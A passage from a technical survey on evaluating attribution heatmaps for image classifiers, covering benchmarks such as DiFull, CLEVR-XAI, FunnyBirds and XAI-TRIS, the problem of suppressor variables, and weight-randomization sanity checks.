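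Grad-CAM fails the test, even though it does well in the ordinary grid pointing game. It averages the gradients for each feature map into a single weight, then applies that weight everywhere, including positions where the gradient was zero. For example, in a 2×2 grid, a single feature map with a positive weight might have activations that add up to 6 in the duck's cell and to 3, 2 and 1 in the others. Grad-CAM then assigns 6/12, or 0.5, of the attribution to the duck's cell and the other half to cells that had no influence. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, assigns nothing to those cells and scores 1.

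How much this counts against Grad-CAM in practice depends on the network. When a CNN averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, the gradient of the logit is the same at every position of a map, so averaging the gradient loses no information. DiFull deliberately makes the gradient vary by position, which exposes a fault that would not appear in such a CNN. The fault can appear without any rewiring in networks whose final layers treat positions differently.

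The same algebra explains another of the paper's concerns, that researchers usually compare Grad-CAM at the last feature maps with gradient methods at the pixels. If $w_k$ is the weight of feature map $A^k$ in the linear layer and $Z$ is the number of positions, Input×Gradient computed at the last feature maps gives

$$\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

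at position $(i,j)$. This is exactly the Grad-CAM heatmap before its final ReLU. A benchmark that reports a large gap between the two methods on such a network is measuring the effect of the layer. Rao and colleagues accordingly evaluated all methods at the same layers. They also found that smoothing some gradient-based heatmaps after computing them improved their localization considerably.

A score of 1 on DiFull is a modest achievement. The test can show that a method assigns importance to cells that cannot matter, but not whether it finds the important pixels inside the connected cell. A heatmap that ignored the network and coloured that cell at random would also score 1. The result also applies to a network modified for the test, rather than the original network that people want explained.

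## Rendered scenes in which every object is known: CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds

Software that renders an image can record which object each pixel belongs to, so nobody has to outline the objects by hand. It can also render the scene again with one object missing. In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, a network answers questions about scenes of simple solids, and each question determines which objects belong in the ground-truth mask. In FunnyBirds, a network classifies cartoon birds, and the experimenters remove a beak or a tail to measure how much the output changes.

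### From question to mask in CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR is a dataset for visual question answering, in which a network receives an image and a question about it and picks one of 28 possible answers. Each image shows 3 to 10 cubes, balls and cylinders at random positions on a grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, metal and rubber. The software that generates each question also writes a short program to compute the answer from a list of the objects in the scene. Arras and colleagues used this program as a source of ground truth, because its intermediate steps pick out the objects on which the answer depends. They generated 10,000 new images with about 140,000 questions, and obtained each object's outline by rendering the scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for every object.

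"What is the material of the large ball?" is one of 39,761 simple questions, which ask for one attribute of one object. Its program starts with all the objects, keeps the large ones, then the balls among those, checks that exactly one object is left, and looks up its material. The pixels of that ball form the single-object mask. A second mask contains every object in the scene, whatever the question. It provides a weaker check, which relies only on the fact that the grey surface should not help the network answer.

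The other 100,000 questions are complex. They involve counting, comparing or spatial relations, and their programs have up to 24 steps. No single rule determines which objects matter, so Arras and colleagues built several masks of increasing size. One question, for example, concerns the objects that are the same size as a shiny ball. The narrowest mask, Unique, contains only what the program singles out, in this case a small brown ball. The next, Unique First-non-empty, adds the last set of objects that the program finds before it answers, here three other small objects. Union adds the objects from all the earlier steps except the first, so it also includes a large purple cylinder that is shiny but not a ball. The all-objects mask is again the widest.

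### The network and the pooling of colour channels

The network is a Relation Network trained on the original CLEVR images. Four convolutional layers process a 128×128-pixel image while a recurrent network turns the question into a list of numbers. The network then combines every pair of positions in the last feature maps with the question and passes each combination through four further layers. It adds up the results and classifies the sum. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

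Arras and colleagues scored heatmaps only for correct answers, because a network that answers wrongly may have used the wrong object. In one of their examples, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a rubber ball that was yellow. Every attribution method scored 0.0 on the mask of the ball. The heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder, which the network had probably used for its answer.

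The rule for pooling a pixel's three colour-channel scores into one can make a large difference. Suppose a pixel has scores of 0.3, −0.4 and 0. Adding them gives only −0.1, because the positive and negative scores mostly cancel. The largest absolute value is 0.4. The sum of squares is 0.25, or 0.09 if negative scores are first set to zero. Arras and colleagues tested ten rules and kept the one that scored highest for each method and measure. The largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy, and the squared rules worked best for mass accuracy.

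Arras and colleagues did not square Grad-CAM's scores because the method needed no pooling. Squaring can raise mass accuracy without changing the order of the pixels, so Grad-CAM is at a disadvantage on mass accuracy but not on rank accuracy.

The network correctly answered "metal" to the question about the large ball. Each method explained the logit for "metal", and its score was the share of pooled attribution on the ball's pixels. LRP scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.80, guided backpropagation 0.58, the gradient 0.25 and Grad-CAM 0.19. SmoothGrad scored only 0.03, although its average over all simple questions was 0.60.

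### How the methods ranked on CLEVR-XAI

The table gives average scores for the simple questions. The chance levels follow from the average mask sizes, which are 428 pixels for the target object and 2,654 for all objects.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
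| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Random heatmap | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The order was much the same on the complex questions. LRP's mass accuracy there rose from 0.82 on the narrowest mask to 0.96 on the widest.

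These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its score on the single-object masks, which someone explaining a network without ground truth can't do. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline, but only 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its developers recommend.

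LRP's tuning deserves some suspicion, because Samek helped to develop the method. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from BIFOLD, a research institute involved in that work, he says he was "extremely happy" with the result. The team tried many combinations of LRP rules, and the ε-rule did very poorly when they applied it to every layer. But excitation backpropagation, which is LRP with the α₁β₀-rule throughout and has no such settings to adjust, came second, so tuning can't account for most of the lead.

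Grad-CAM's poor result has at least two causes. First, the last feature maps have only 7×7 cells, so each cell covers more than 300 pixels of the image, while the average small target has 189. When the target had more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Second, Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, the problem that DiFull exposed. This average discards differences between positions, which arise in a Relation Network because it processes pairs of positions through several nonlinear layers before adding the results.

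Guided backpropagation did better than its results on photographs would suggest. About four fifths of the attribution it placed on objects fell on the target. A pure edge detector would respond to all the objects in a scene, 6.5 on average, and put only about a sixth on the target, so guided backpropagation depends on the question on this network.

### What the network's accuracy proves

Using the single-object mask as ground truth assumes that the network's answer depends on the target object and on no other object. High accuracy supports only the first part of this assumption. CLEVR assigns attributes at random, so the other objects give almost no information about whether the large ball is metal. A network that answers 98.2% of such questions correctly must therefore be getting information from the target, but the other objects could still influence its answers.

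The network has to find the large ball before it can identify its material, and it may do so partly by ruling out the other objects. Large targets cover between 125 and 2,040 pixels and small ones between 40 and 548. These ranges overlap because objects stand at different distances and partly hide one another. A ball of 300 pixels could be either size, and comparing it with its neighbours would help determine which. The Relation Network is built to compare positions in pairs. If it does use the neighbours, a faithful heatmap should give them some of the attribution, but scoring against the single-object mask would count that as an error.

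Integrated Gradients put 97% of its attribution on objects but only 71% on the target, so 26% fell on neighbouring objects, compared with 11% for LRP. LRP is more accurate if the network ignores the neighbours, but Integrated Gradients could be more accurate if the network uses them. The evidence against methods that highlight the grey surface is stronger, though Arras and colleagues concede that the masks leave out shadows, which may help the network recognize shapes.

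Arras and colleagues tested their assumption that the network looks mainly at the target object by using questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. The average mass accuracy of the three best methods changed by at most 0.02, and they took this as confirmation. But a network asked for the colour of "the small shiny thing" still has to work out which thing that is, so it may also look at the other objects to rule them out. The test also relies on the heatmaps that the masks are meant to evaluate.

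*XAI-Units* (2025) objects more generally that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so it accepts ground truth from synthetic data only in combination with handcrafted models, whose workings are known. Researchers still infer from the task what a network uses. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and treats any attribution to the background as an error, since the background doesn't predict the class. This is too strict, because an uninformative background can still help a network cancel noise.

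*AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reuses the CLEVR-XAI images for a different task, in which a network must identify the more common material in the scene. It scores heatmaps against a mask of all the objects, on the grounds that the network must use every object of the dominant material and that a single-object mask would count most of the correct attribution as wrong.

A direct test would be to render the scene again without the neighbours and check whether the logit for "metal" changes. Arras and colleagues used only unaltered images so that the network would not see anything unlike its training data. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including altered images in the training.

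### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings. These can form 2,592 different birds, and 50 of them, picked at random, are the classes. Every bird has the same neutral body with its class's five parts attached, and the software varies the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, and most of the networks scored 98% or more.

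Hesse and colleagues measure how much a network relies on a bird's tail by rendering the same scene without the tail and recording how far the logit for the bird's class falls. This is model-based ground truth, since the drop is measured on the network under test. The new image shows whatever was behind the tail, so there is no grey patch to distort the network's output.

A bird without a tail could still be unfamiliar to the network, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training images. A bird with missing parts may fit several classes, so the training treats all classes that have the remaining parts as equally correct. *Tell me why* (2025) names the unfamiliarity of altered images as one problem with earlier tests that FunnyBirds solves.

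However, the classes use so few of the 2,592 possible combinations that four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. Even without the tail, which has the most variants, only about one bird in seven would be expected to match a second class. The training therefore teaches the networks to give the same answer when a part is missing, so removing one part may barely change the output even if the network normally uses that part.

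Suppose a network can recognize a class by either its wings or its tail. Removing only one of these parts changes nothing, so each looks unimportant when measured alone, but removing both would leave the network unable to recognize the class. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single removals assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which a real network need not do.

### Completeness, correctness and contrastivity

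FunnyBirds scores explanations by part. A part's importance is the sum of the attribution inside its outline, slightly widened to include the edges. A part counts as highlighted if its share of the total attribution exceeds $t$. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which applies the benchmark to newer methods, the software tries values of $t$ from 0.01 to 0.50 and picks the one that best balances missing parts against superfluous ones.

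Completeness combines four checks:

- The data check (CSDC) uses the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the class. It finds the set that best matches the heatmap and reports how much of it the heatmap highlights.
- The preservation check (PC) removes all the parts that are not highlighted. The network's prediction should stay the same.
- The deletion check (DC) removes the highlighted parts, after which the prediction should change.
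- Distractibility (D) looks at parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. It is the share of these that the heatmap leaves unhighlighted.

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{CSDC}+\text{PC}+\text{DC}}{3} + \text{D}\right)$$

The preservation and deletion checks remove several parts together, so they can detect reliance on either of two parts, such as the wings or the tail, which single removals miss. Like CLEVR-XAI, the data check uses the network's near-perfect accuracy to infer what the network must use, without removing any parts.

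Correctness compares the order of the parts in the heatmap with their measured effects. With $\bar\rho$ as the average rank correlation over the test images,

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

Suppose that removing the wings, tail, feet, beak and eyes lowers the logit by 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and that the heatmap gives these parts 6, 3, 1, 2 and 0 units of attribution. Only the feet and the beak are in the wrong order. The rank correlation is 0.9, which rescales to a correctness of 0.95 for this image. A random order would score 0.5 on average, so correctness scores look better than they would on a scale where chance is 0.

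Contrastivity tests whether the heatmap changes with the class it is supposed to explain. Suppose a bird shares its wings and beak with class A, and its tail and feet with class B. The wings and beak should receive more attribution in the heatmap for A than in the one for B, and the tail and feet should receive less. Hesse and colleagues use only images where removing the parts confirms that they matter to the network in this way. The chance score is again 0.5.

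### How methods and models ranked on FunnyBirds

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The table shows the overall scores for four methods on three networks. Each overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. The number in brackets is the rank correlation used to calculate the correctness score. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

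| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.10) | 0.66 (0.40) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 (0.34) | 0.81 (0.18) | 0.82 (0.30) |
| RISE | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.62 (0.12) | 0.77 (0.58) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 (0.10) | 0.64 (0.08) | 0.57 (0.02) |

BagNet had the best overall score, 0.90. It is a CNN that classifies small patches independently and adds up the results, so it is unusually easy to describe with a heatmap. A version of LRP for transformers scored 0.86. ProtoPNet, which explains its classifications with similar patches from training images, scored 0.48, and its correctness of 0.24 means it tended to rank the parts in reverse order. Retraining VGG-16 or ResNet-50 changed the overall score by up to 0.023 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked, so the difference between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on VGG-16 is too small to matter.

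Correctness scores were low throughout. On the standard ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a completeness of 0.86, but its correctness, measured by rank correlation, was only 0.18. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the right parts but gave little indication of which mattered more. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be at fault, or that a heatmap is too simple a description of the network. Training with missing parts may also contribute, because if removing any one part has little effect, the order of the effects depends on small differences.

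The scoring rule also favors larger parts because, as *SIC* (2025) points out, it sums the attribution within each part without adjusting for the part's size. A heatmap that spreads its attribution evenly over the bird would rank the parts by area, with the eyes near the bottom even if the network depended on them.

Grad-CAM ranked last on CLEVR-XAI but narrowly first among the methods tested on VGG-16 in FunnyBirds. Blur affects scores less when attribution is summed within a part, as in FunnyBirds, than when it is compared pixel by pixel, as in CLEVR-XAI. The networks and tasks also differ, and neither benchmark shows how good Grad-CAM is in general. Integrated Gradients did fairly well on both, though on CLEVR-XAI it needed a suitable baseline.

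### Replacing a part instead of removing it

The FunnyBirds scores are based only on removing parts. Swapping one part for another would measure something slightly different, because a new beak both removes evidence for the bird's class and adds evidence for others. The resulting image would also be less familiar to the network, because training included birds without beaks but never a complete bird that mixed the parts of two classes.

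*DECAF* (You, 2026) scored attribution methods on FunnyBirds against the effects of two kinds of replacement. Averaged over the three networks, Integrated Gradients reached a rank correlation of 0.27 and RISE 0.30. A reference ranking, based on how much the output changed when the parts were altered in a different way, reached only 0.32. The difference in alteration cannot explain the whole shortfall, because a similar reference on ImageNet reached only 0.37 even though both rankings used the same alteration. That reference used the size of each change and ignored its direction, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the effect of removing a part as the only measure of its importance, and not to expect any heatmap to come close to a perfect score.

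Intervention works even when the network is inaccurate, which gives it a clear advantage over the inference in CLEVR-XAI. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the FunnyBirds design to black silhouettes of the birds and to time series that trace their outlines. Their time-series classifier was poor, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63. They could still measure the effect of removing a wing, because they needed to know only what the classifier used, not whether its predictions were correct. In CLEVR-XAI, there would be no reason to believe that such an inaccurate network was using the target.

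## Pixels that help the model but carry no class information: the XAI-TRIS benchmark

Researchers disagree about whether a good heatmap should highlight suppressor variables, which are pixels that carry no class information but help a network cancel noise in the pixels that do. The XAI-TRIS benchmark counts attribution to these suppressors as a false positive.

### An image with two pixels

Suppose the class $y$ is +1 or −1, each half of the time. Pixel 1 contains the class signal plus some noise $d$, and pixel 2 contains only the noise:

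$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The noise is independent of the class, so guessing the class from pixel 2 alone is no better than tossing a coin. Pixel 1 alone is an unreliable guide. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of pixel 1 gives the right class 69% of the time. The best model subtracts one pixel from the other:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

This model is always right. Its gradient is 1 for pixel 1 and −1 for pixel 2, so a heatmap of absolute values puts half its attribution on a pixel that is independent of the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces the problem with the same example.

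Other attribution methods do little better. An image with $y = 1$ and $d = 3$ has pixel values of 4 and 3. Input×Gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, both return scores of 4 and −3, which gives pixel 2 a share of 43%. A deletion test would also rate pixel 2 as important, because setting it to zero reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%.

The suppressor's share can be much larger than half. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss a case in which the noise in the two pixels is correlated but not identical. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear model weights the pixels in the ratio

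$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in pixel 1 as in pixel 2, the suppressor receives 71% of the total weight.

Haufe and colleagues also give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. In photographs, part of the background may show how strong the light was, which helps a network correct the brightness of the object. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a watermark that overlaps an object, where a network may use information about the watermark to remove its effect on the object.

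### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues collect results published since 2014 showing that the problem affects most popular methods. For linear models, gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights, so they give a suppressor whatever weight the model gives it. Later proofs show the same problem in Integrated Gradients and in LIME and Shapley values, which can be applied to any model. LIME blanks out random parts of an image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, average the effect of adding a feature to sets of other features.

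Their proposed requirement is the statistical association property. A method has this property if it assigns importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target:

$$R_i \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_i \text{ and } y \text{ are statistically dependent}$$

The gradient fails this requirement in the two-pixel example. Meeting the requirement is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A watermark that appears only on horse photographs is associated with the label, so a method that meets the requirement may highlight the watermark even when the network does not use it.

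Wilming and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, built a benchmark around this requirement, using linear data in which every statistical dependency was known. Most of the methods they tested, which included LRP, LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish suppressors from important features.

For linear models, a remedy had existed since 2014. The Pattern method replaces each pixel's weight with a measure of how closely the pixel varies with the model's output:

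$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

In the two-pixel example, the output equals $y$, so the score is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. The calculation needs a set of images as well as the model, because it is impossible to tell from the weights alone that the pixels share their noise. If the two pixels were independent, the same weights of 1 and −1 would mean that both carried useful information.

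### Class patterns and backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64×64 pixels, with one or two tetrominoes (the four-block shapes from the game Tetris) on a noisy background. The class depends on a T-shape and an L-shape in one of four ways:

- **Linear:** The T appears near the top left in one class, and the L near the bottom right in the other. The mask always includes both positions, because the absence of a shape is as informative as its presence.
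- **Multiplicative:** The shapes have the same positions, but they scale the background instead of adding to it. In random noise, this changes the contrast inside the shape and leaves its average brightness the same.
- **Rigid:** A single T or L appears at a random position, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. The mask follows the shape.
- **XOR:** Both shapes appear in every image. In one class they both brighten the background or both darken it. In the other class, one brightens it and the other darkens it.

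The statistical association property is defined for single features, so it does not cover the XOR images properly. Each shape is bright in half of the images in each class, so the class is associated with the combination of shapes but not with any single pixel. Taken literally, the property would rule out every pixel. The masks still include both shapes because Clark and colleagues also accept features that are tied to the class by construction.

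Except in the multiplicative case, an image is a weighted sum of the shape pattern $a$ and the background $\eta$, after scaling to make them comparable:

$$x = \alpha\,a + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

Clark and colleagues used white noise, correlated noise and greyscale ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. White noise is independent at every pixel, so pixels outside the shape don't help cancel the noise inside it. The correlated noise is white noise blurred with a filter that has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which makes neighbouring pixels nearly equal. A pixel just outside the T then acts like pixel 2 in the two-pixel example, because it contains almost the same noise as its neighbour inside the T but none of the signal.

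XAI-TRIS trained a linear logistic regression model, a four-layer fully connected network, and a small CNN with four convolutional layers. It set the signal weight $\alpha$ for each dataset to bring accuracy to at least 80%. The table shows the signal weight and the CNN's average accuracy.

| Class pattern | White noise | Correlated noise | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (90.1%) | 0.02 (99.9%) | 0.10 (93.9%) |
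| Multiplicative | 0.64 (100%) | 0.04 (98.5%) | 0.30 (91.3%) |
| Rigid | 0.575 (100%) | 0.375 (100%) | 0.60 (99.9%) |
| XOR | 0.10 (100%) | 0.10 (100%) | 0.20 (100%) |

In the linear task, the CNN was more accurate with correlated noise than with white noise, even though the signal was weaker. One would expect this if the CNN cancelled the background by comparing neighbouring pixels, but accuracy alone doesn't show which pixels it used.

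### Measures and baselines

XAI-TRIS uses relevance rank accuracy and relevance mass accuracy, under the names "precision" and "importance mass accuracy". Clark and colleagues prefer mass accuracy for detecting false positives.

They also use the earth mover's distance, which treats attribution as earth that has to be moved onto the mask. Moving it costs the amount times the distance. With $\mathrm{OT}(R, G)$ as the lowest possible cost of turning the heatmap into an even layer over the mask, and $\delta_{\max}$ as the greatest distance between two pixels,

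$$\text{EMD score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(R, G)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

The heatmap and the mask are first scaled so that each sums to 1. The greatest distance in a 64×64 image is about 89 pixels, so moving the attribution by an average of 9 pixels gives a score of 0.90. This measure penalizes near misses less, but its useful range is narrow because a random heatmap scores about 0.70 in the rigid task and 0.875 in the others.

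The benchmark has four baselines, all computed without the model. Two are edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. The others are a random heatmap and the image itself, with its pixel values used as scores.

### Which methods beat the baselines

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on images that all the applicable models classified correctly. In many cases, mass accuracy was 0.5 or less, so at least half of the attribution fell outside the shapes. Only four combinations in their main comparison averaged above 0.8, all for the CNN in the rigid task: LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values) on white noise, and LRP on ImageNet photographs. The shape in this task covers less than 2% of the image before blurring enlarges it, so these scores are far above chance. Clark and colleagues caution that the rigid task needed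 a strong signal, which made its shapes unusually conspicuous.

None of the four successes came from a correlated background. With that background, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in both the rigid and XOR tasks. In the rigid task, it had the best EMD score and mass accuracy of any method for the fully connected network, and nearly the best for the CNN.

The Laplace filter succeeds partly because the background is smooth and the shapes have fairly sharp edges. It also performs the same kind of subtraction as the best model in the two-pixel example. It compares each pixel with its neighbours, which cancels the noise they share, and records the result at the central pixel. The gradient of a network that performed this subtraction would highlight the neighbours as well. The filter's success therefore shows that these shapes are easy to find without a network, but not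 that an edge detector explains a network's decision.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. By rank accuracy, most attribution methods beat the baselines in most combinations of task and model. So the heatmaps often ranked the right pixels highly but also spread a lot of weaker attribution over the background. The claim that attribution methods do no better than edge detectors holds for some tasks and measures, especially for shapes on smooth backgrounds.

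PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the Pattern method to deep networks, did well in the linear task, as in earlier work. PatternAttribution also had the best mass accuracy for the fully connected network in the XOR task with white noise. Both methods did worse when the shape's position varied. LIME failed in every task on the 64×64 images but did better on an 8×8 version.

Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps were usually worse on correlated noise than on white noise, most clearly for mass accuracy in the rigid task. They attribute this to suppressors, and some heatmaps for the linear model and the fully connected network do show halos of attribution just outside the shapes. But the signal weight in the rigid task was also lower for correlated noise (0.375, compared with 0.575 for white noise), which made the shapes fainter and may explain some of the worse results.

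### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to remove suppressors from heatmaps of non-linear models. The method first fits a linear model that imitates the network near the image it is explaining, usually with LIME. This local model has weights $w$ and output $\tilde{y} = w \cdot x$, and may give weight to suppressors. PatternLocal then applies the Pattern calculation to training images, counting those most similar to the image more heavily:

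$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. Gjølbye and colleagues use the local model's output instead of the true label because an explanation based on the true label would describe the task rather than the network.

They demonstrate the method on a case with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and three inputs:

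$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, which the best model calculates as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At a point where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient of this product is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the third input, which is pure noise, gets half of the attribution. PatternLocal changes the scores to $(-1, 2, 0)$, up to a common factor.

The exact zero depends on the size of the neighbourhood the method uses around the explained image, because the published derivation is based on the correlations of the whole dataset. If the inputs are normally distributed and the method gives weight only to images very close to the explained one, the inputs vary almost independently within that neighbourhood. The calculation then returns the local model's original weights, including the suppressor's.

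Gjølbye and colleagues used XAI-TRIS to compare PatternLocal with LIME, five gradient-based methods and the two edge filters. Their main results are for a fully connected network. PatternLocal did significantly better than all the others in the XOR task and in the rigid task with white noise. In the rigid task with correlated noise, it beat the other attribution methods but performed the same as or worse than the edge filters.

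These are best-case results, like the CLEVR-XAI scores. For each dataset and signal strength, Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials to find the settings that brought the heatmaps closest to the masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including LIME's, while the gradient and guided backpropagation had none. PatternLocal also needs representative, aligned training images, which is realistic for medical scans but not for ordinary photographs. Even so, on brain scans with artificial lesions, it did worse than the gradient-based methods unless only the highest scores counted.

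Another experiment gives better evidence on the role of suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal weight in the XOR task at 0.2 and gradually replaced the white noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable, while all the other methods' scores got worse. Since the signal weight did not change, fainter shapes cannot explain the decline.

### Whether a heatmap should show suppressors

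The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to use a pixel. If the noise $d$ in the two-pixel example increases by 1, both pixels increase by 1 and the output stays the same. The output does not depend on the noise, which is why the model is always right. But if someone edits the image to increase only pixel 2 by 1, the output falls by 1, so the model does respond to that pixel. Haufe and colleagues argue that such examples call into question the idea of a model "using a feature".

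The two sides use different ground truths. XAI-TRIS derives its masks from the data, and the corresponding mask for the two-pixel image contains only pixel 1. The gradient heatmap attributes equally to both pixels, so its mass accuracy is 0.5. Model-based ground truth includes both pixels, because changing either one changes the output by the same amount. By that standard, equal attribution is correct, and a heatmap that leaves out pixel 2 is incomplete.

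A low score on XAI-TRIS therefore shows that a heatmap is a poor guide to where the class information is, but not that it misrepresents the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) takes the model-based approach and, like *XAI-Units*, pairs constructed data with a constructed network.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown. The interventional version draws these features independently of the known ones, while the observational version draws values that normally occur together with the known ones. The paper argued that the right choice between them depends on the application, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes this as a fundamental design choice.

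Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they set the features that each version ranked highest to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, so that ranking is the better guide for an applicant who wants to change the model's decision. In a second experiment, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. It spread credit among correlated genes, including some that the model had left out.

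But being "true to the data" in this sense does not guarantee the statistical association property. When the observational version is applied to the two-pixel example with strong noise, revealing pixel 1 first gives little information about the class, so pixel 2 gets nearly all the credit for making the answer clear. If pixel 2 is revealed first, it gets no credit. Shapley values average the two orders, so each pixel gets about half. Haufe and colleagues therefore include this version among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors.

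For scientific discovery, data-based ground truth is the more useful standard. Clark and colleagues give the example of researchers who choose a gene as a drug target because a heatmap highlights it. If the gene is a suppressor, changing it cannot affect the disease, and the work is wasted. A doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted may also distrust a model that is sensibly using the tissue to correct for noise.

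Model-based ground truth is more useful for people who maintain a model. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and pixel 2 no longer contains the same noise as pixel 1. The two-pixel model now subtracts unrelated noise, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 64%, lower than with pixel 1 alone. A heatmap that omitted pixel 2 as a false positive would have hidden this weakness. Developers deciding which inputs they can safely delete also need to see the suppressors.

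Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or to remove the influence of sex from other features, such as those in a CV. A heatmap highlights sex in both cases, so to tell them apart, an auditor has to know both how the features are related in the data and how the model combines them.

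## The same images shown to differently trained models: pasted objects, watermarks and relabeled photographs

A heatmap that outlines a watermark may look the same whether the network relies on the watermark or merely responds to its edges. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by showing the same image to networks that have learned different things. Because the image's edges, brightness and composition stay constant, any difference between the heatmaps must come from the networks. Experimenters also need evidence, independent of the heatmaps, that the networks differ, and most get it by adding or removing a feature and measuring accuracy. Even then, establishing how much a heatmap should change is harder than establishing that it should change.

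### Randomized weights and labels

The simplest version of the test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to an ImageNet network, block by block from the output downwards, and compared each new heatmap with the original. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same, so they can't show what the network learned. Guided backpropagation also kept highlighting plausible parts of the image for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

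With Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the shape of a bird remained visible in one example after several of the network's blocks had been given random weights. For both methods, the rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high for absolute scores but fell to zero for signed scores almost as soon as the top layers changed. The absolute scores stay similar because both methods multiply by the pixel value. If one pixel has the value 0.9 and another 0.1, random gradients of the same typical size give the first pixel an absolute score nine times as large on average. The absolute scores therefore contain a faint copy of the image, whatever the network has learned.

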